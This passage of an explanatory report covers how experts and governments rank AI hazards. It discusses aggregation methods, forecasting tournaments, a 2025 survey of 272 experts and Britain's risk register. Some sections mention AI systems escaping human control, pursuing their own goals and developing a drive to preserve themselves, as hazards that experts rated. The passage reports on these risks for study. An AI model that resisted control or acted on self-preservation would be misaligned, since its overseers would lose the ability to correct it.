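A drawback of the feedback is that the final figures don't show why an expert moved. Someone who sees that the group's average is 12% might go from 30% to 20% because of a good argument, or only to stop being the outlier. The written reasons can show which, if people write them carefully. Anonymous writing keeps loud people from dominating the discussion, but it is a slow way to find out why somebody disagrees. Participants in the tournament, which was not a Delphi survey, also argued in writing, mostly under anonymous usernames, and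 some described the experience in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that other people's notes often seemed hastily written. Another had wanted calls to examine assumptions.

### The Carnegie Mellon method: together, with the same facts

A group at Carnegie Mellon University instead brought people together to rank risks in person. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) write that earlier rankings described risks in widely varying ways, and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible. In their method, risk experts define the hazards and describe each one on a standard summary sheet. Members of the public, or any other group, then rank them. This partly meets the objection that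 risk experts have no special expertise in values, although the experts still choose which facts go on the sheet.

The ranking has four steps:

1. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone, by overall impression.
2. Each participant says how much the attributes on the sheets matter, such as deaths in an average year or in the worst single event. The organizers calculate the order that these answers imply, and the participant compares it with the first one.
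3. The group discusses the hazards and agrees on an order.
4. Each participant ranks the hazards alone again, and may depart from the group.

In the second step, a participant who cares most about deaths but has ranked cyberattacks above pathogens will notice the conflict and can correct either the ranking or the stated values. The calculation doesn't override anyone's judgment. Fischhoff (2013), who helped develop the method, includes among its design principles that it should "aid, not replace judgment".

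The developers tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports the results for 218 risk managers. Participants' rankings by overall impression were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones, which suggests that both procedures measured the same thing. Different individuals and groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Participants rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at 4.76 on a scale from 0 to 6. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of risks, which the researchers call high-variance.

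Rising agreement could mean that people learned something or that they gave in to the group. In a statistical analysis of the final private rankings, the group's ranking had more than twice as much influence as the participant's own first ranking. Participants' first rankings still had some influence, so people had not simply copied the group.

The method has also worked in China, which is encouraging for talks between Chinese and American experts. Xu, Florig and DeKay tested it there because earlier research had found that Chinese and American people differ in ways that affect decisions (*Evaluating an analytic–deliberative risk-ranking process in a Chinese context*, 2011). An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010), describes five groups of eight or nine people who ranked ten environmental hazards in a Chinese city.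 The researchers looked for greater deference to technical experts and more skepticism about public participation, and found hints of cultural differences but none that substantially affected the method's validity. Agreement rose here as well. The groups were all Chinese, though, so the test doesn't show what happens when people from two rival countries have to agree on one ranking.

Discussion also can't supply missing evidence. In three American workshops in 2012, members of the public used the method to rank ten threats to the country. One group put a terrorist nuclear detonation first and another put it sixth. The groups disagreed about how likely it was, and the estimates on their summary sheets covered too wide a range to settle the matter. A summary sheet on AI escaping human control would have the same problem.

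The choice between the two methods is partly practical. A Carnegie Mellon workshop can take five or six hours and handles about ten hazards comfortably, while a Delphi survey can cover 24 hazards and reach hundreds of people in many countries. A sensible compromise would be to run a Delphi survey first and then hold workshops on the few hazards where experts still disagree.

### Four rules for combining answers

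Experts' answers alone do not settle the ranking. In this invented example, seven experts estimate the chance that each of three hazards will cause a catastrophe.

| | Cyberattack | Pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts, each | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Two experts, each | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| One expert | 1% | 2% | 40% |
| **Average estimate** | 2.1% | 2.3% | **6.9%** |
| **Median rank** | **1st** | 2nd | 3rd |
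| **Borda points** | 8 | **9** | 4 |

Loss of control ranks first by average estimate only because of one expert's answer. That answer improves the ranking if the expert has studied the hazard and the others haven't, but distorts it if the expert is careless or wants to push a favorite issue up the list.

The organizers find a hazard's median rank by sorting its seven ranks and taking the middle one. Cyberattacks come first because four of the seven experts ranked them first. The lone expert could now estimate 4% or 90% without changing the result, which protects the ranking against exaggeration but also discards a serious warning.

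With Borda points, a hazard gets one point from each expert for every hazard that expert ranks below it. With three hazards, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. The pathogen wins because no expert put it last. The weakness of this rule is that the result depends on what else is on the list. If the organizers delete loss of control and count again, cyberattacks beat the pathogen by four points to three, although no expert has changed their mind about either. A delegation that can add or remove hazards could therefore change the order of the rest.

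The fourth rule weights experts by tested accuracy. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, in which experts first answer test questions whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. They give ranges instead of single numbers, for instance by naming a value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below. Experts get a high weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they predicted and are narrow enough to be useful. Those who do badly enough get no weight. If the lone expert in the example failed the test, the average for loss of control would fall from 6.9% to 1.3%. If the same expert did well enough to get half of the total weight, with the others sharing the rest equally, the average would rise to 20.7%.

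This rule is attractive when the test questions resemble the real one. An engineer who estimates the failure rates of known valves well will probably do the same for a new valve. Organizers can test AI experts on next year's benchmark scores, but they have no past AI catastrophes to ask about, so they have to assume that experts who are good at predicting benchmark scores are also good at judging the risk of catastrophe.

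### When there is no joint order

Governments negotiating a common list would probably vote or bargain rather than average probabilities. Three delegations, A, B and C, might arrive with these orders:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Cyber | Biological | Loss of control |
| 2nd | Biological | Loss of control | Cyber |
| 3rd | Loss of control | Cyber | Biological |

A and C rank cyber above biological, and A and B rank biological above loss of control, so cyber beats biological and biological beats loss of control, each by two to one. Loss of control nevertheless beats cyber by two to one, because B and C rank it higher. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle in which every hazard loses to another. Borda points don't break the tie, because each hazard has one first, one second and one third place, which gives it three points. The median ranks are also equal.

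Each delegation's order is consistent, so better evidence or clearer definitions might not remove the cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can always turn individual orders into a consistent group order while meeting three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it compares any two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't let one person dictate the result.

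A chair could decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. If the delegations vote first on cyber against biological, cyber wins and then loses to loss of control. A chair who wants cyber to win can start with biological against loss of control, because biological wins that vote and then loses to cyber. If the first vote is loss of control against cyber, loss of control wins and then loses to biological. All three procedures look fair, and the delegations could present the result of any of them in a communiqué as their "joint" order of priorities.

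A reader of such a communiqué should therefore ask for the separate rankings and the rule used to combine them. When the rankings form a cycle, the three hazards should be reported as equals and listed alphabetically. That is enough for many uses. In *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks*, officials at the US Department of Homeland Security sought consensus on which threats stood out from the rest. Three delegations could likewise agree that cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks all stand out from fraud.

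### Measuring agreement

Two statistics describe how similar rankings are. Spearman's rho compares two of them. If n is the number of hazards and d is the difference between the two ranks that a hazard received, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If one government ranks five hazards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is high even though the governments disagree about which hazard is the worst, which may be all that their ministers need to know.

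Kendall's W covers any number of rankings at once. If m people rank n hazards, the organizers add up the ranks that each hazard received, subtract the average total from each total, square the differences and add them to get S. Then, again without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal. In the example with seven experts, the totals are 13 for cyberattacks, 12 for the pathogen and 17 for loss of control, and the average is 14. S is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and W = 168/1,176, or about 0.14, which is low. In the voting cycle, the three delegations' rankings give every risk the same total, so W is 0.

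A high value on either measure shows that experts agree, but they may all be wrong. Experts have often read the same papers, trained in the same departments and used the same models, so a hundred of them may provide only a few independent opinions. If they all study a summary sheet that contains an error, deliberation may also lead them to agree on that error. The only way to test their accuracy is to compare their judgments with what happens.

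### How accurate experts have been

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made such a comparison possible. The Forecasting Research Institute took 89 experts and 80 superforecasters through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The median forecasts of domain experts (specialists in the risk in question) were a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, far more than the million deaths on the scale that the 272 experts used.

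The experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. That figure is the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

Four months of discussion, with money offered for persuading others, barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. In support of this explanation, they found that people who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the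 next few years. These people also overestimated how worried the others were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups did badly on the AI questions, and that superforecasters did worse than experts.

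| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

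One interpretation of the gap is that the experts are more likely to be right, because they work closer to the technology and were less surprised by how fast it moved. Superforecasters may assume that things change slowly, which works well for most subjects but badly for AI. If they underestimated how capable AI would become within three years, they may also be underestimating how much it could harm people by 2100.

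The opposite reading is that specialists overrate their own subject, partly because people who think a danger is large are more likely to devote a career to it. The answers to the climate questions fit this reading. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. The participants who were best at predicting what others would say, whichever group they belonged to, also gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source.

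The resolved questions weaken the case for preferring superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence about danger, since a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will control the results. Four questions are also a small sample, particularly as the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, affected all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the near-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Weighting the participants by their tested accuracy, as Cooke's rule does, would therefore leave their disagreement about the long run largely unchanged.

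The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a middling forecaster and one in the top sixth. But it was not clearly more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. A government asking experts about the next two or three years should therefore put a trend line beside their answers and ask them to justify any departure from it.

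### Why AI experts disagree

Field's survey suggests that part of the dispute is about what AI is, which can't be seen from probability estimates alone. The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control. The clusters partly overlap, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

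The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. About 63% of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This theory holds that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. That may help, but the survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the other respondents about the more difficult parts of ordinary machine learning.

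A more direct way to find the source of a disagreement is to ask both sides what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Experts from two governments could do the same without first agreeing on a probability or on how to rank the risks.

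The original tournament also has questions that will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

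## What 272 experts ranked highest in 2025, and how firm that order is

Most earlier surveys of experts asked about the danger of AI as a whole, and few compared one AI hazard with another. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts to make that comparison. The five hazards with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. The survey is good evidence that most of these hazards should be taken seriously, but weak evidence that any particular one should rank first.

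### How the survey worked

The experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least three substantial research contributions or at least two years of relevant work, for instance at an AI laboratory, policy institute or government agency. Nearly half of those whose employer is known worked at universities, while 12 worked for governments and nine for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers state that it did not influence how they collected, analyzed or reported the data.

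The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in two more Delphi rounds, in October and November. Of the 272, 214 took part in all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the hazards they claimed to know about. For each hazard, they divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The researchers then averaged the expected severity and the chance of catastrophe across the experts who had rated that hazard.

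The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The top five are close to a tie

These are the results for business as usual.

| Hazard | Experts in the field | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
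|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"False information" here means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation is a separate hazard on the list.

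The average severity scores of the first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by only 0.05 points. An expert who moved 5 of their 100 points up one severity level would change their own score by that much, so the order of the top five means little.

The chances of catastrophe are further apart, but their confidence intervals are wide, and a figure of 17.5% would fit inside all five. Some of the differences are probably real all the same. If the averages for two hazards are independent, the margin of error on the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For dangerous capabilities and false information that is √(4.75² + 4.6²), or about 6.6 percentage points, and the gap is 8.7. For dangerous capabilities and power centralization the margin is about 8 points and the gap only 3.5, which could easily be chance. (Some experts rated both hazards in a pair, so the calculation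 is rough.)

The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics ties for first on average severity but comes fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. False information drops out of the top five on that measure because the experts gave higher chances to AI pursuing its own goals (about 17%) and to governance failure (about 14%), among others. The interactive chart in MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts hazards by chance of catastrophe by default, so the top five it first shows differs from the one in the study's abstract.

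The chart's caption describes its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but they show the average number of points that experts put on that level. The figure of 21.5% therefore doesn't mean that about a fifth of the experts predicted a catastrophe. The same average could come from a panel in broad agreement or from a few very worried people among many calm ones. The second possibility deserves attention because Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe.

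Different experts rated different hazards, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Part of the order may therefore reflect who rated which hazard. If experts on dangerous capabilities are more pessimistic in general than experts on false information, they will give dangerous capabilities a higher score than the other group would have. The data are public, so others could test this by comparing two hazards only among experts who rated both.

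### Eighteen risks above 10%

The experts gave 18 hazards at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These include the five in the table, as well as AI pursuing its own goals, governance failure, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The researchers chose 10% as a reference level for comparing the answers and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a hazard across it. The confidence interval for false information, for example, starts below 9%.

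These figures can't be added to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, because 18 chances of 10% would come to 180%. If the catastrophes were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. They are probably not independent, since a single cyberattack made possible by a hasty release could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If the hazards overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The researchers did not ask experts for the combined chance, so the survey does not show where it lies between these extremes.

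Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every hazard by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and considerably reduced the chance of catastrophe for hazards where that chance started high.

| Hazard | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
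| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Five hazards stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental harm figure comes from the smallest group of raters in the survey. In written comments, experts attributed much of the persistence to economic structure. One called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

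The researchers offer three explanations for the larger falls. Experts may have thought those hazards easier to reduce, they may have assumed that work on them was already under way, or the hazards may have fallen more because they started higher. The last explanation doesn't account well for competitive dynamics, which started below dangerous capabilities and fell by about as many percentage points. One expert thought that industry could do "very easy things" to make the race less intense, such as forming a mutual insurance company whose members police each other. The same expert was less certain about races between countries, which diplomats would have to deal with.

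It is also unclear what mitigations the experts imagined. For dangerous capabilities, one expert listed controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release. For cyberattacks, another imagined that all sides would acquire the same AI tools and reach a rough balance. The researchers kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a specific one, such as a share of national income, would anchor people on a number that few could interpret. They accept that this made comparisons between scenarios noisier. A government can't use the figures to estimate the effect of a particular policy.

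### What counted as a catastrophe

The 21.5% is the chance of a catastrophe, which on the severity scale could mean more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. These thresholds are equivalent only if each death is valued at $100,000. Governments often put a money value on preventing a death when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. If a government used $10 million, a million deaths would count as $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. Even at $1 million per death, they would count as ten times the threshold.

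The implied value of a death also varies between levels. "Substantial" harm starts at one death or $1 million, and "severe" harm at roughly 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. At "catastrophic", the value drops to $100,000. In the first draft of the scale it was $10,000, because catastrophic financial losses started at $10 billion. The researchers raised that threshold to $100 billion because pilot testers found it too low and some of the hazards already cost more than $10 billion a year. Severe losses still end at $10 billion, and one expert asked where to put a loss between the two amounts.

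As a result, hazards that mainly cost money can reach the top level with much less harm than hazards that mainly kill. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be catastrophic on this scale, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another spread the $100 billion over five years, got $20 billion a year, and concluded that AI-aided financial fraud had already passed the threshold. Neither example involves harm comparable to a million deaths. The researchers acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easy to quantify, but the published averages don't separate one kind of catastrophe from another, so ministers should not read 21% as the chance of mass death.

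Saeri and colleagues reply that any single scale for 24 such different hazards will be imprecise. They adapted the best scale they could find and tested it on six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they filled in the survey. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. Asking experts separately about the chance of a million deaths and the chance of a $100 billion loss would also solve much of the problem, but it would lengthen an already long survey.

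Outside forecasts are a weak check on the figures. The researchers find their results consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, and cite a question on the website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. But for an estimate of 20%, an order of magnitude allows anything from 2% upward. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced far lower chances, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Since that threshold is 800 times as high as the survey's, these results neither contradict nor support the survey.

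### Hazards that the scale handled badly

The experts' comments show that they counted indirect harm in conflicting ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, including racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its effects belonged under other headings. Either approach is defensible, but everyone contributing to a ranking needs to use the same one. Competitive dynamics does harm only through other hazards, so it may have tied for first place because some experts took the first approach. One of them revised their scores for it after reading other people's comments, reasoning that racing could lead to quite severe harms.

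The experts also disagreed about the baseline. One asked whether to count all the harm AI contributes to or only the harm that would not have happened without it. The example was a statistical formula for kidney function that works worse for some patients and makes them less likely to get a transplant. How much harm the formula does depends on whether those patients would otherwise have had a better test or none. The same question arises for fraud and cyberattacks, which were costing billions before criminals had AI.

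The two hazards with the highest chance of catastrophe, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", overlap. Deliberate misuse fits both, but only "dangerous capabilities" covers accidents and an AI system's own aims. The researchers argue that finer categories would have asked too much of the experts, who already had to rate each hazard in two scenarios and then rate who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

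The scale had no column for AI welfare, and the comments on it differed even more. One expert thought the risk was more than 99.999% likely to amount to nothing, but that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Others were thinking of harm to people who wrongly believe that AI systems have feelings. The researchers' statement that all 24 hazards keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations is therefore better read as applying only to the 23 hazards other than AI welfare.

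### The experts' "top three concerns"

The researchers also asked all the experts to pick up to three hazards that concerned them most over the next five years. Everyone saw the whole list, so this second ranking avoids the problem of different experts rating different hazards.

| Hazard | Experts who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
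| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each picked three hazards at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each hazard. The top choice got roughly twice that share, but almost three-quarters of the experts left it out, so they were far from agreeing on the greatest danger.

Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five by severity, are missing here. The most striking difference is for overreliance on AI, which ranked 8th among the concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick hazards outside their own field because those hazards are salient, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation fits one expert, who chose overreliance because it gradually erodes human judgment and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. The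 severity scores cover harm over only five years, so they capture little of that concern.

The ranking also depends on how the list divides the hazards. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and many experts who feared for public debate presumably had to choose between them. If the organizers had merged these two and left the other hazards alone, the merged hazard would have come first unless more than three-quarters of those who picked loss of consensus reality had also picked disinformation. Merging weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities could have put weapons back in first place.

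Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralization are in the top five for both average severity and concern, and the experts put the chance of catastrophe from each above 10% even under pragmatic mitigations. Because these three hazards rate high on all three measures, a government could reasonably take them from the survey as a group, without ranking them.

### Who is exposed and who should act

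The survey's firmer findings are about vulnerability and responsibility. For nearly all the hazards, experts rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that make and enforce the rules. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

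The researchers tested how far the experts agreed on these ratings. One condition for consensus was that at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Agreement was higher at the top even though the condition is harder to meet there, since only two answers on the five-point scale are within a point of the highest one, while three are within a point of the middle. The researchers did not apply this test to severity, for which experts had given a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating.

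The experts did not all agree about responsibility. One objected that calling a regulator responsible for AI fraud is like calling a judge responsible for crime, since both exist to hold someone else to account. The researchers regard disagreements about responsibility as largely about values, and those about vulnerability as largely about facts that better evidence could settle.

### Whose views these are

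The researchers could track 826 invitations, and 163 of those invited (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI have more reason to respond or volunteer, and the researchers concede that the panel may be more concerned than experts in general. Specialists also rated severity only for their own subject, which they may be especially worried about.

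The researchers defend surveying specialists by arguing that general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical hazards apart. This argument supports the order better than the probabilities, because the order by chance of catastrophe would still be correct if every group of specialists exaggerated the probabilities by the same proportion. If some groups exaggerated more than others, the order could be wrong too.

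The panel was also mostly Western. The study's supplement gives a region for 211 of the 272 experts.

| Region | Experts |
|---|---|
| North America | 91 |
| Europe | 76 |
| Asia | 17 |
| Oceania | 15 |
| Middle East | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 |
| Africa | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

North America and Europe account for 79% of these. According to MIT, the panel included experts from Asian institutions such as Tsinghua University in Beijing and South Korea's AI safety institute. But 17 people can't represent the range of opinion in China, India, Japan and South Korea, or show how those countries differ.

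The supplement doesn't break the ratings down by region, and there would be too few ratings for most regional comparisons. About 31% of the whole panel claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. If the 17 Asian experts had the same mix of expertise as the panel, about five of them rated that hazard and about two rated environmental harm. The researchers wanted at least ten ratings before they treated a result as stable. All 17 could name their top concerns, but with so few people a share of 27% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

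A comparison between North America and Europe would be more realistic since, on the same assumption, about 28 North Americans and 23 Europeans rated weapons and cyberattacks. A study of whether Chinese and American experts rank AI hazards differently would need a much larger Chinese panel and would have to give both groups the same list and scale.

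## How governments rank AI risks

Governments rarely publish a list of AI hazards ranked from most to least serious. The closest equivalents are risk registers and other national assessments, and the tiers and categories in laws and standards. Observers also infer a government's priorities from what it tests, regulates and funds, although this is the least reliable guide to what its officials fear.

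### How Britain scores a worst case

The UK government published its latest risk register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on July 14, 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk belongs to the department that deals with the subject day to day. That department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that planners find plausible after ruling out very unlikely extremes, and estimates its likelihood and impact. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then challenge the estimates.

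The scales below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition. The likelihood bands are the same in 2026.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

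Officials rate each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of impact, including deaths, financial losses, disruption to essential services, environmental damage and harm to Britain's international relations. They then combine the seven scores into one, which implicitly weights the kinds of harm against each other.

Britain's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than the one the 272 experts used. An AI-aided attack that killed 5,000 people would get Britain's top score for deaths, but it would be one level below the top on the experts' scale, where a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths. The monetary value that the British scale implies for each death also rises with the score, from roughly £1 million at the bottom to £10 million at the top, because deaths increase about fivefold from one score to the next while costs increase tenfold. On the experts' scale, the implied value fell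 at the top level.

The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change faster. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They then plot attacks and accidents on the same matrix, despite the different periods. For example, a cyberattack with a 15% chance of happening within two years and a flood with a 15% chance within five both score 4. If the cyberattack threat stays constant, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.85^2.5, or about 33%, which would score 5.

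A score also describes only one version of an event. The pandemic scenario in the 2026 edition assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and it has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. A milder pandemic would be more likely and less harmful, so the department's choice of scenario largely determines the risk's place in the matrix. The 272 experts spread their points over every level of severity. To compare its register with their survey, a government would have to score several versions of each event.

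### Where AI stands in the British lists

The 2026 register has 95 entries, counting eight linked scenarios, and none of them is AI. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the new entries include cyberattacks on water infrastructure and on data infrastructure, accidental disruption of data infrastructure, a general "digital resilience failure" and interference in democracy. Defence Online (2026) counts seven additions and reports that the government sees AI as accelerating the sophistication and spread of cyberattacks. AI could therefore raise the scores of several entries even though it has no entry of its own. Departments have to show how AI affects the acute risks they are responsible for, but the public scores don't show how much AI adds to each risk.

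The UK government leaves AI out of its risk register because the register covers acute risks, which are events that require an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, from climate change to plant pests, but doesn't score their likelihood or impact. Officials argue that chronic risks are too systemic and enduring for the usual probabilistic methods, so they gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

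The analysis has four pages on AI, which cover biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, child abuse material, lost jobs, a smaller tax base, inequality and energy use, and link AI to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The officials don't say which of these matters most. They warn that an AI arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse, but they don't discuss AI systems escaping human control.

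In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include that danger. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that AI was already in the Chronic Risks Analysis and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The department's register covers the full range of AI risks to the country, so it is probably the closest thing Britain has to an official ranking of AI hazards, but Jarvis didn't disclose how the department scores or orders them.

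The division between acute and chronic makes sense for the people who use the register. An emergency planner can store water for a drought but can't do much about a slow change in the labor market. The division works less well for AI as a whole, because some AI hazards would be sudden. The government could argue that it plans for consequences more than causes, and that a hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or a computer program cut the supply. But the people restoring the power may need to respond differently, because an AI system or criminals using one might adapt to their repairs, which a storm doesn't do. Whether AI deserves its own entry depends on how different their response would have to be.

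The public register also leaves out some of what the government knows. Officials group the most sensitive risks by theme and plot the average of their scores. If one attack scored 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and another scored 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood, the group would appear at 3 for both, which matches neither attack. The Chronic Risks Analysis was classified until it was published, and its entry on end-to-end encryption is still only a title because the government is reviewing its analysis.

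Departments also have an interest in the scores. A high score can support a request for money, while a low one can spare a department awkward questions about why it isn't prepared. The department responsible for the risks of AI is also responsible for its growth, and the Chronic Risks Analysis openly mixes the two aims. Its AI entry lists growth and higher tax revenue among the benefits of acting on the risk, and another entry mentions the government's ambition to have a British technology company worth a trillion dollars by 2035. This doesn't prove that anyone changed a score, but it is a reason to value the independent panels.

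### An American assessment that declined to rank

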